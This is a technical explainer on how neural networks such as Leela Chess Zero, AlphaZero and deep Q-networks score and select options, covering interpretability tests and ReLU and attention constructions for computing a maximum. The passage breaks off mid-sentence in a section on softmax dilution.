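# How neural networks score alternative options and select one of them

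## What it would mean for a network to compare its options

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units. Its designers choose how the units are arranged, and training then adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, so nobody writes down how the finished network turns an input into an output. When the network runs, each unit takes on a value called an activation. The activations in the last layer determine the output, usually one of several possible chess moves, words or steering directions, for example. A network compares its options if it computes a score for each of several possible outputs and uses the relative scores to select one. A network can also pick the best option without evaluating any of the others, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, have to look for the comparison in the activations.

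*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from chess, a position in which White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Suppose White has two other candidate moves, a quiet rook move and a quiet king move.

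Two networks could both play the knight move but compute it differently. The direct network maps the position straight to the move. A reader's comment on Erik Jenner's post about the project, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, describes a rule it might use: a knight to g6 is often right when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. This rule produces the knight move without scoring the rook move or the king move. The comparing network scores all three moves, say 3 for the knight, 1 for the rook and 0 for the king, and then selects the move with the highest score.

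On this board, an observer could not tell the two networks apart. If we add a black bishop that can capture on h4, the comparing network should give the knight move a lower score and play the next-best move without any further learning. The direct network will keep playing the knight move unless its rule happens to cover bishops. But a direct network with enough rules would also handle the bishop, so behaviour on unusual positions can only hint at how a network chooses its moves.

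### Search and look-ahead

Much of this discussion starts from the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under that definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that it represents explicitly. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its results, an approach Hubinger called "very mechanistic" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but is not an optimizer, because the search was done by the person who designed it. The direct network does not search either, so it is not an optimizer in this sense, however well it plays.

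Requiring an explicit objective is too strict a test of whether a network compares its options. Jenner points out in his post that a chess network could search using many chess-specific rules of thumb without representing the goal of winning anywhere. Learned search therefore has a slightly weaker meaning here: a procedure acquired in training that considers several options inside the network, evaluates them and selects one based on the evaluation.

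Look-ahead means using represented future moves to choose the present one. Unlike comparison, it can follow a single line. A network could represent the knight to g6, the pawn's capture and the rook's checkmate, register that the line wins, and play the knight without ever scoring the rook move or the king move. Had the line turned out badly, Jenner suggests, such a network might simply play some "safe" move instead. That would still be look-ahead, but arguably not search. Evidence that a network represents its own future moves therefore doesn't show whether it compares options, and Jenner and colleagues, who found such evidence, state that they did not test for comparison. A network could also compare options without look-ahead, by scoring all three moves from the present board alone and playing the best.

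### Scores, values and propensities

An option is any action, move, plan or answer that a system could choose in a given situation. An option score is an internal quantity attached to one option that is higher when the option is better or more likely to be chosen. This definition covers two quantities that are easy to confuse, value and propensity. A value is an estimate of how good the outcome will be, for a state or for an action taken in a state. A propensity is how strongly the network tends to choose an option, whatever the reason.

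The network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), the chess engine that Jenner and colleagues studied, has a policy head, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a separate value head, which gives one estimate of how good the current position is. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected puzzles in which an intermediate layer favours the right move and the final output favours a wrong one. In 97.0% of these puzzles the two heads disagreed, with the value head giving the player choosing the move a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move that the policy head ranked first.

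A logit is the raw output number for an option. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

where z(i) is the logit of option i and the sum runs over all options. If the three scores above are logits, the knight gets about 84%, the rook move 11% and the king move 4%. The argmax is the operation that returns which option has the largest score, here the knight, and discards the rest. Winner-take-all names a process that reaches a similar result by competition: units that stand for different options suppress one another until one remains active.

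### Four tests for comparison

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, describes the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent problem in the field. The following tests and their order are this report's own. Each test checks something the earlier ones do not settle, and any of them can give a false positive, because of either the network or the experiment.

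1. Rejected options have scores that an investigator can decode. The activations must yield a number for the rook move and the king move even though the network plays the knight. The pass is false if the decoding tool works out the scores by itself from the position of the pieces, which the activations also carry.

2. The scores track quality and not only propensity. Training can tie the two together, which makes a false pass easy. Leela's developers trained the policy head to match how often a search program visited each move, and that program visits promising moves more. The policy logits will therefore correlate with quality over ordinary positions even if they record nothing except a leaning. The informative positions are those in which the network errs.

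3. Changing a rejected option's score changes the choice. Raise the rook move from 1 to 4, leave the knight at 3, and the rook move should come out. It matters that the experimenter raises the rejected option. Lowering the chosen one would also flip a network that accepts any option above some bar and compares nothing. A false pass occurs when the intervention merely damages the network, so that the favourite's lead collapses and another move comes out by accident.

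4. Identifiable components take in several scores and leave one winner. The component's output should depend on how the scores stand to each other, and disabling it should spoil the selection while the scores themselves survive. A component that acts after the decision can look much the same: it reads the winner, amplifies it, and changes the output when an experimenter removes it. The softmax and argmax that engineers attach to the output do not count, since training did not produce them.

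### The tools

A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. To look for option scores, a researcher might train a probe to predict how a strong engine rates the rook move. However, the probe may learn to compute the rating itself instead of reading it from the network. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) reports that a probe can decode a good deal even from random features, so researchers train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights for comparison. When Jenner and colleagues probed Leela for the square where the player's move after next would land, accuracy peaked at 92%, compared with 15% on the random copy.

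*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a further check, which measures a probe's selectivity. This is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a task with random labels, which it can solve only by memorising. The two checks can disagree. Probes on one layer of the language model ELMo identified parts of speech about as accurately as probes on a random representation, but with much higher selectivity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clean result, in which probes for whether a running count was odd or even scored at least 0.9997, while the averages for probes trained on shuffled labels stayed between 0.498 and 0.502. Barez and colleagues stress that even a result like this shows only that the information is present, and later layers may never use it.

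The logit lens needs no training. It applies the network's own output layer to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives the logits the network would produce if computation stopped there. Sandmann and colleagues adapted it to Leela by switching off everything the later layers would add and feeding the activations of all 64 squares to the policy head. In one puzzle with a forced checkmate, the leading move was a queen move at the input stage, then a greedy capture, a check by layer 9, a rook move at layer 12, and the winning knight sacrifice only at the output. The method takes little compute and gives a number for every legal move at every layer. These numbers are propensities because they come through the policy head. An early layer may also store its information in a format that the output layer decodes incorrectly.

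Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. The experimenter takes two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the puzzle and a corrupted version with one piece added, and replaces some of the activations in the puzzle run with the corresponding ones from the corrupted run. If the network then no longer chooses the knight move, the overwritten activations carried information that it needed and that differed between the two boards. Jenner and colleagues chose corruptions that strongly affected Leela's move but barely affected a weaker network, to exclude differences that a network could detect with shallow rules of thumb.

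*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of copying determines what an experiment tests. Copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean one shows which are necessary for the behaviour, while copying from clean into corrupted shows which are sufficient to restore it. Corrupting one component changes nothing if another can do the same job alone, and restoring one changes nothing if the job also needs another that is still corrupted, so an experimenter who tries only one direction can miss part of a mechanism. The paper also describes path patching, which alters only what one component passes to one other component. This is especially useful for testing a suspected selector, because it can distinguish a component that carries the scores to the output from one that boosts the result without carrying them.

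Ablation removes a component's contribution, by overwriting its activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs. A drop in performance shows that the network depended on the component, at least if removing random components of the same size does less harm. The absence of a drop shows much less. Networks often contain backups, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that these restored about 0.7 of what a removed component had contributed. Researchers can also ablate a single direction, for example the one a probe has found. If h is the vector of activations and w the probe's direction, they replace h with

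h − (h·w / |w|²) w

which leaves nothing along w. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* warns that "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test", and redundancy is one good reason: the network may represent the same score a second time, along a direction that the probe did not pick out.

Steering adds something to the activations instead of removing something from them. The experimenter picks a direction d of unit length, a strength α and the typical size n of the activations in that layer, and replaces h with h + α·n·d. If d encodes the score of the rook move, a positive α should make the network play that move. Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela to put less weight on parrying the opponent's threats, and the share of puzzles it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Steering with 50 random directions had far less effect. This control guards against mistaking general damage to the network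 for evidence about d, because a random push of the same size should do about as much damage.

In chess, the effect of these interventions is commonly measured by the change in a move's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Jenner and colleagues report that in one of Leela's layers, patching the square where the player's move after next would land lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. That reduces a probability of 50% to 13%, but one of 99% only to about 94%. Raw probabilities therefore mislead, because the same change in log-odds looks large or small depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a similar discrepancy in a language model's recall of facts when they compared probability with the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer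 minus that of a wrong one. In one experiment, the relative effect of patching at the last word of a fact's subject was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference.

Log-odds have a catch of their own for anyone studying comparison. With softmax outputs, the log-odds of option i equal

z(i) − ln Σ exp(z(j))

with the sum running over every option except i. They fall when the option's own logit falls, and equally when a rival's rises. In the rook example, raising the rook move's logit from 1 to 4 cuts the knight's probability from 84% to 27% although the knight's own logit has not moved. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the answers one by one for a related reason: a patch that damages the network indiscriminately can raise the logit difference just by pulling down a wrong answer that stood high. An experiment on comparison has to report the logit of each option separately, or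 it cannot tell a promoted rival from a broken favourite.

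## Why value heads and action-value outputs do not show comparison

Networks that play games often output an estimate of how good the position is, or a number for every available action, including those the system does not take. In the best-known systems, a program outside the network compares these numbers, either when the system acts or earlier, during training, so the outputs fail the fourth test. They do seem to pass the first three when there is a number for every action, because an investigator can read the scores of the rejected options directly, and raising one of them above the rest changes the choice.

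### AlphaZero and its tree search

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its network, which has a policy head and a value head, like Leela's. The value head outputs a number v between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack of 20 layers that both heads share and probes those layers for human chess concepts.

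The value head cannot rank moves by itself, because v describes the position before a move. To choose a move with it, a program has to try each legal move, run the network on each resulting position, and compare the values. The same is true of the value head of an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

AlphaZero uses a more elaborate procedure, Monte Carlo tree search. The program starts from the current position and plays out many simulated lines. For each move a, it keeps count of n(a), how often it has tried the move, and Q(a), the average value of the positions that those tries led to. At every position along a line, it picks the move with the largest

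Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where P(a) is the policy head's probability for the move, N is the total number of tries from that position and c is a constant. As Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explain, the rule favours moves that have turned out well or that the policy head rates highly, but also moves that the search has rarely tried. When a line reaches a new position, the program runs the network on it and adds the resulting value to the averages of the moves that led there. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training. In matches, it played the move with the most visits.

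Suppose the policy head gets the knight puzzle wrong and gives the quiet rook move 0.80, the knight move 0.15 and the king move 0.05. After 16 simulations, the search has tried the three moves 13, 2 and 1 times and found average values of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. With c = 1, the totals are 0.43 for the rook move, 0.80 for the knight move and 0.20 for the king move, so the next simulation tries the knight move. If its average value stays high, the knight move will eventually have the most visits and AlphaZero will play it. AlphaZero as a whole has then compared its options, but its network has not, because each run of the network evaluated one position and the three totals existed only in the search program.

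AlphaZero and Leela both play worse without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) entered three versions of AlphaZero in a tournament. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, it scored 2470 with 400 simulations per move, 1992 with the value head alone and 1777 with the policy head alone. Leela's figures were 2858, 2418 and 2292. Choosing a move with the value head takes one run of the network per legal move, about 30 in a typical position, plus a program that picks the best result, whereas the policy head gets a single run. The value head's higher rating therefore doesn't mean that it contains a better comparison than the policy head.

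### What the policy head learns from the search

The policy head is a harder case, because it does give a number for every move in one run. AlphaZero's developers trained the network to minimise

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + k‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game, π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to move a, and p(a) is the policy head's probability. The last term only keeps the network's weights θ small, with k setting how strongly. The middle term is smallest when p equals π. If the search gave 560 of its 800 visits to the knight move, 200 to the rook move and 40 to the king move, training pushes the policy head towards 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The rejected rook move's 0.25 does come from a comparison, but the search program made it. The network only has to learn that positions like this one go with numbers like these.

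Grill and colleagues' analysis makes it possible to see how much comparison the training targets contain. They show that the visit shares approximate

λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

where λ shrinks as the number of simulations grows and α is whatever number makes the shares add up to one. Because α depends on the values of all the moves, so does every share. With the priors and values from the example above and λ = 0.1, which corresponds to 94 simulations, the knight gets 80% of the visits, the rook move 19% and the king move 1%. Now lower the knight's value from 0.6 to 0.3 and leave everything else alone. The rook move's share rises to 58%, although its own value and prior have not changed. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) gives an intuitive reading of the formula: these are the shares at which every move has the same total under the selection rule.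 A network that has learned to reproduce such shares will output numbers that go up when a rival gets worse, and an observer could easily take this for a comparison inside the network.

Some of the numbers may not result from a comparison. Grill and colleagues point out that the visit target improves only for moves the search tried at least once. A low probability can therefore mean that the search examined a move and found it bad, or that it never tried the move.

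The policy's probabilities for rejected moves still carry information about how good those moves are. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes the policy of a recent Leela network as "not the search itself, but the network's distilled approximation of it". When this network failed a puzzle, the solution was its second choice in 71% of cases. Further training on games against itself, without search, raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9%. The gains came from solutions that the original network had ranked second or third, and none came from solutions to which it had given a probability below about 5%. This is partly expected, since this kind of training can only reinforce moves that the network sometimes plays. In any case, a network can rank good alternatives just below its top choice without having compared them.

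Sandmann and colleagues found positions where Leela's policy head does not match the search that produces its training targets. They ran that search on the puzzles that Leela solves in an intermediate layer but not in its output. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, which was also the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If the policy head repeated the search's comparison, it should have played the right move in nearly all of them. Positions like these probably never came up in training, so the network was applying what it had learned from other positions. The value head usually agrees with the search on these puzzles, but to find that out, the investigators had to run the network separately on the positions after the right move and after the move the policy head preferred. The run that produced the policy did not compute those two values.

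### One output per action

A deep Q-network outputs a value for each action rather than a probability. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the design for seven video games. The network receives the last four frames and has between 4 and 18 outputs, depending on how many actions the game allows. The output Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward if the player takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less.

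Code outside the network chooses the action. In the example code for an action-value network in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one function runs the network and returns a value for each action, so a game with six actions gives six values. The program that calls this function then picks the action with the largest value, except when it picks a random action to explore.

The output layer could not make the comparison even in principle. Each output is a weighted sum w(a)·h + b(a), where h is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer, and no connection runs from one output to another. The hidden layers might compare actions before that, but nothing in the outputs shows that they do. Training also treats actions one at a time. The program takes a past step in which the player took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′, and adjusts the network to bring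 Q(s, a) closer to

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′ and γ is the discount on later rewards. If γ is 0.9, the immediate reward is zero and the values in s′ are 5, 2 and 1, the target is 4.5. This is again a comparison made by the training program, and the network learns only the number that came out of it. Engineers can even split the comparison between two sets of weights. In double Q-learning, which Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used for their own agents, the current network picks the best next action and an older copy supplies its value. Using the same numbers for both jobs tends to produce overestimates.

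The dueling network that Wang and colleagues propose comes closer to an internal comparison. It splits into two streams after the early layers. One stream estimates the value V(s) of the state, and the other gives each action an advantage A(s, a), which says how much better the action is than the state's overall value. The network then combines them:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − mean of A(s, a′) over all actions a′

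Without subtracting the mean advantage, the Q-values would not uniquely determine V and the advantages, since one could add 5 to V and subtract 5 from every advantage without changing any Q. A variant subtracts the largest advantage instead, but Wang and colleagues preferred the mean because it makes training more stable.

With V = 10 and advantages of 3, 1 and −1, the three outputs are 12, 10 and 8. Raising the second advantage from 1 to 4 changes them to 11, 12 and 7. The first and third outputs each drop by 1, although their advantages haven't changed, because the network subtracts the mean advantage from every output and that mean has risen from 1 to 2. From outside, this looks like competition between actions. Wang and colleagues stress that the subtraction is part of the network and not a separate step, so in a sense the network does compare actions. However, its designers wrote the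 comparison in by hand, and it doesn't select an action. Subtracting the same amount from every output leaves the ranking unchanged, and the calling program still has to find the largest one.

### One move per run

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a transformer could play chess without search. They used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million games, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The network takes a position and one move as input and outputs a distribution over 128 bins of win percentage. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move, takes the mean of each distribution, and plays the move with the highest mean.

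The system therefore selects the player's move outside the network. When the network evaluates the rook move, it has no access to the score it computed for the knight move and would have to work it out again from the position. As a result, the system can be indecisive when several moves win. Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so several winning moves can end up in the top bin, and the system then chooses among them somewhat arbitrarily. In one game it passed up a checkmate in three moves for one in five. To address this, they used Stockfish's choice when the five best moves all scored above 99%. They also replaced the score of any move that would cause a draw by repetition with 50%. Both fixes operate on the scores after the network has produced them.

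They also trained two variants. One predicts the value of a position, and the other, called behavioural cloning, predicts Stockfish's best move directly. The table gives results for small versions with 9 million parameters. Kendall's τ measures how well the network's ranking of the moves agrees with Stockfish's. It is 1 when the two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Network predicts | Input | Runs per choice | Puzzles solved | Kendall's τ |
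| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of a move | Position and one move | One per legal move | 83.3% | 0.259 |
| Value of a position | Position after a move | One per legal move | 77.5% | 0.215 |
| Best move | Current position | One | 65.7% | 0.116 |

Only the behavioural-cloning network has to choose a move within a single run, and it did worst. This doesn't show that networks are bad at comparing moves internally, because the training data also differed: the action-value network had 15.3 billion examples and the others about 530 million. When Ruoss and colleagues gave all three the same amount of data, the results largely confirmed that the larger dataset explained the action-value network's lead.

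### The softmax and a third move

Policy heads and behavioural-cloning networks pass their logits through a softmax, so a move's probability can change when only another move's logit has changed. For example, if A and B are the only moves and have equal logits, lowering B's logit by 1 raises A's probability from 0.5 to e/(e + 1), or about 0.73.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines a softmax policy that doesn't use a neural network. The policy stores a separate parameter for each action in each state, but lowering the parameter for action A still makes action B more likely in that state.

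The problem comes up when someone intervenes inside a network, for example by patching activations that carry information about B, and finds that A has become more likely. Either some internal mechanism raised A because B got weaker, or the softmax simply redistributed B's probability. To tell these apart, the experimenter can check whether A changes relative to an unrelated third move, C. Under a softmax,

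ln(p(A) / p(C)) = z(A) − z(C)

so B's logit cancels out. Start with all three moves at one third. If the intervention only lowers B's logit by 1, A and C both rise to 0.42 and the ratio between them stays at 1. If it also adds 0.5 to A's logit, because B had been suppressing A, then A rises to 0.55 while C stays at 0.33, and the ratio becomes 1.65.

This control can miss a real effect. If weakening B raises the logits of all its rivals equally, A will not change relative to C. The subtraction in the dueling network behaves this way. Reporting the raw logits would reveal the shared rise, though it cannot change which rival scores highest. The control can also give a false positive. If A and B have something in common, such as moving the same piece, the patch may have directly disturbed the network's information about A. Repeating the test with several choices of C, including moves that resemble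 A, makes a false positive less likely.

### Do accurate values require comparison?

These networks may still compare options internally, and there is a serious argument that a network with accurate action values must. The value of a chess move depends on the opponent's best reply, which depends on the player's best answer to that reply. An accurate value is therefore the result of many comparisons, and a network that estimates these values accurately in new positions has to evaluate consequences somehow.

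Memorisation cannot explain the results of Ruoss and colleagues. Only 14.7% of the boards in their test set, mostly from the opening, and 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, yet their largest network solved 95.4% of the puzzles and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans. Depth also seemed to help. With the number of parameters held fixed, puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7% with 2 layers to 81.3% with 16. Ruoss and colleagues note that a transformer might use successive layers to carry out successive steps of a search.

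The results on depth are less clear than those two figures suggest. The 4-layer network solved only 40.5%, fewer than the 2-layer network, and going from 16 layers to 32 brought no improvement. The largest network had a tournament rating of 2299, well below the 2711 of the Stockfish version that labelled the data.

The bigger problem is that a network can produce the same number a comparison would without comparing anything. It might learn from Stockfish's labels for thousands of similar positions that a certain weakness around the king lowers the chance of winning by about 30 percentage points. The argument from accuracy does rule out a lookup table and makes it likely that the network represents threats and replies in some form. But if the network does compare options while it evaluates a move, they may well be the opponent's replies to that move rather than the player's own alternatives.

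An experiment could test for this directly. Suppose the network is evaluating a move to which the opponent has three replies, which would leave the player with a 40%, 70% or 90% chance of winning. The opponent should pick the first, so the move is worth 40%. Suppose also that researchers have found a score for each reply in the activations and can change them one at a time. If the network takes the minimum, raising the 90 to 95 should leave its estimate at 40. Raising the 40 to 80 should raise the estimate to 70, which is now the lowest score. Lowering the 90 to 30 should lower the estimate to 30. A network that adds up patterns would respond at least a little to all three changes. If the estimate follows the minimum, the researchers could then apply the fourth test and look for the component responsible.

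For a network that scores all the player's moves in one run, the equivalent experiment would be to raise the evaluation of a rejected move in the middle layers. The favourite should remain the top choice until the rejected move's score exceeds the favourite's, and checking a third move should rule out the softmax as the cause of the effect.

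## How transformers and recurrent networks can select the largest score

To find a comparison inside a network, researchers need to know how the network could carry it out. After scoring every option, a network still has to find the largest score and pass on which option it belongs to, using only the operations its architecture provides. Feedforward layers, attention and recurrent connections can all do this, in quite different ways.

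### Pairwise comparison in feedforward layers

The units in many networks apply the rectifier, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. This is enough to compare two scores:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

In the chess puzzle, the knight move had a score of 3 and the rook move had 1. The larger of two scores a and b is b + ReLU(a − b), which here is 1 + ReLU(3 − 1) = 3. With the scores swapped, ReLU(1 − 3) is 0 and the formula still gives 3. Myrisiotis (2026) notes in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* that one hidden layer is enough for this, because b can pass through the layer as ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). A comparison therefore takes three units.

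With more options, the network can compare the scores in pairs, then compare the winners in pairs, and so on until one score is left. Each round halves the number of scores, so n options take log₂ n rounds, rounded up. Three moves take two rounds, and a typical chess position with 30 legal moves takes five. AlphaZero's 20 shared layers would be enough for this.

The tournament returns the largest score but not the option it belongs to. A simple way to recover the option is to subtract each score x(i) from the maximum m and compute

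mark(i) = ReLU(1 − k(m − x(i)))

where k is a positive constant. The winner's mark is always 1, and any option that trails by at least 1/k gets 0. With k = 1 and scores of 3, 1 and 0, the marks are 1, 0 and 0. The next layer can use the marks as gates. If each option comes with a number c(i) between 0 and 10 that describes it, then ReLU(c(i) − 10(1 − mark(i))) equals c(i) for the winner and 0 for the losers, and the sum over all options is the winner's number.

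The marks fail when two scores are very close. If the rook move had scored 2.5 instead of 1, its mark would be 0.5. Raising k to 4 brings the mark back to 0, but the marks still fail for scores less than 0.25 apart. No ReLU network can avoid this completely, because its output changes continuously with its input, while the winner changes abruptly when one score overtakes another.

### Depth and width

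For several years, researchers suspected that computing an exact maximum required as many hidden layers as a tournament has rounds. *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) disproved this by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where a tournament needs three rounds. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (Rueß, Averkov and colleagues, 2026) used a computer search to extend the result to twelve numbers. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) then proved that two hidden layers are enough for any number of inputs. One hidden layer is too few even for three inputs. Two other preprints from October 2026, cited in *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (2026), have titles stating that two hidden layers suffice.

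These shallow networks find the largest number without the rounds of a tournament, so no unit holds the winner so far. Myrisiotis gives one for six numbers, with 17 units in the first hidden layer and 41 in the second. The first layer computes the maxima of various pairs. The second forms 39 combinations of these maxima and takes their absolute values. The output layer adds 21 of the absolute values to some of the pairwise maxima and subtracts the other 18, which cancels everything except the largest number.

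Training seems unlikely to produce such a network for many options. One of the two proofs by Brunck and colleagues divides by n!, which is about 2.7 × 10³² for 30 options. The known minimum precision is much lower, at about √n bits, so a construction that needs less precision may exist.

Safran (2026) proved in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* that a network with two hidden layers needs at least about n²/8 units in the wider layer to compute the maximum of n scores. For 30 options the exact bound is 104 units, while the first and widest round of a tournament needs only 45. The bound is quadratic because the maximum has a kink for every pair of options, where one overtakes the other for the lead, and 30 options form 435 pairs. If the first layer is too narrow, it misses all three kinks for some group of three options. The second layer would then have to compute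 the maximum of those three by itself, which one hidden layer cannot do.

More depth makes the problem easier. The minimum width that Safran proves grows as n² with two hidden layers, n^(4/3) with three and n^(8/7) with four, although the bounds for three or more layers apply only when n is at least 65,536.

Trained networks only need to be approximately right. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2023) showed in *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?* that, for n options, a network with two hidden layers of width n(n + 1), or 930 for 30 options, can make the average squared error as small as desired. Reducing the error further takes larger weights but no more units. With four hidden layers, the width only has to grow as n^(4/3), and with a depth of about log log n, it grows in proportion to n. Any approximation that accurate needs at least n units in the first layer. The feedforward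 layers of large language models have thousands of units each, so neither depth nor width rules out comparing a few dozen options internally.

### Selection by attention

Transformers can select more directly, using attention heads, which move information between positions, such as the words of a prompt or the squares of a chessboard. The receiving position produces a query vector q, and each position i that it can read from produces a key vector k(i) and a value vector v(i). (Despite its name, a value vector need not have anything to do with how good an outcome is.) The head scores each position by the product q·k(i), turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σ weight(i) v(i).

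An attention head can select the best option if each position holds a different option and the query-key products are the options' scores. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors, which carry the options' content. Suppose three options have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2. Their weights are 0.56, 0.34 and 0.09, so the best option contributes little more than half of the output. Multiplying the scores by ten changes the weights to 0.993, 0.007 and practically 0. The output is then almost exactly the best option's value vector, so no separate step is needed to identify that option. If the value vectors contain the original scores, the head can also return the highest score. It would return 1.997 with the larger scale, close to the correct 2.0, but only 1.66 with the smaller one.

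Training can sharpen an attention head by making its queries and keys longer. Multiplying both by c multiplies every score by c², so a factor of 3.2 is enough to increase the scores tenfold (*Sessa*, 2026).

Engineers designed the softmax in an attention head, as they did the one at a network's output, but training determines which numbers enter it and what the head passes on. A head compares options only if training has made its query-key products serve as scores for those options. Researchers have to show that this is true of the heads that pick answers to multiple-choice questions in language models.

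### A transformer trained to find the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no feedforward part, so the head had to select the largest integer. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible sequences.

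The models learned a method very close to the construction above. Gross and colleagues multiplied out the weight matrices behind the query-key products to get the attention score for every pair of query and key numbers. The score hardly depends on the query number, and it rises by about 1.24 each time the key number increases by one. The number 40 therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 39. When they decomposed the table of scores into independent patterns, the strongest pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next. On the value side, the head copies the number it attends to, raising that number's output logit about 22 above the others on average. The copying fails only for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, which are the maximum in roughly 0.01% of sequences. Removing the part of the scores that depends on position left the accuracy unchanged, so the order of the sequence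 doesn't matter.

The attention does not have to be very sharp for this to work. With the average figures, the head gives 40 about 77% of its attention in the sequence 40, 39, 12, 5, and gives 39 nearly all the rest. The logit of 40 is then about 12 higher than that of 39, so the output softmax gives 40 a probability close to 1. The sequence 40, 39, 39, 39 is much harder because the attention weights of the repeated 39s add up, whereas a true maximum would ignore the repeats. The three copies together get 47% of the attention, against 53% for 40, and the lead in the logits shrinks to about 1.5. The path that bypasses the attention head contributes about 2.5 to a typical logit, so it could overturn this lead.

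Gross and colleagues used their account of the mechanism to prove lower bounds on accuracy, which tests how complete the account is. Running a model on all 16.8 million sequences gives its exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A second proof treats scoring, copying and the bypass separately, and only has to cover sequences with at most three different numbers. It takes about 2²⁵ operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31%. The proofs that take the fewest operations, about 2²¹, rely on the whole account, including the regular rise of the scores with size. The best of these guarantees 70.2%, and several others guarantee less than 35%.

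The choice of proof doesn't change how accurate the models are. The guaranteed accuracy drops because a proof has to assume that everything the account leaves out combines in the worst possible way. Each omission is small, but the worst-case errors compound. The bounds were tighter for models whose scores came closer to a single pattern, so the account seems to describe the main mechanism correctly but miss some detail. This is also a very easy case to analyze, because each number has a fixed score that can be read from the weights, whereas the score of a chess move would depend on the whole position.

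### Dilution

The problem with the three copies of 39 becomes much worse when there are many options. The table covers the case where one option is at 2.0 and all its rivals are at 1.5. It shows how much weight the best option gets at the larger scale, and how large the scale would have to be for that option to get 95%.

| Options | Weight of the best at scale 10 | Scale needed for 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
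| 10 | 0.94 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 15.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 19.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 24.3 |

The best option leads by the same amount in every row. The scale needed to select it grows slowly with the number of options, n, but no fixed scale is enough for every n. *Sessa* gives the general rule that the top weight is at least 1 − δ whenever the scale times the gap between the two highest scores is at least ln((n − 1)/δ).

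Words that score far below the top word take much less weight from it than words that score close to it. A thousand irrelevant words with a score of 0.2 would take less than 0.01% of the weight at scale 10, but more than 99% at scale 1.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that dilution is unavoidable in ordinary transformers. If all scores lie within a range of width δ, then no option can get more weight than

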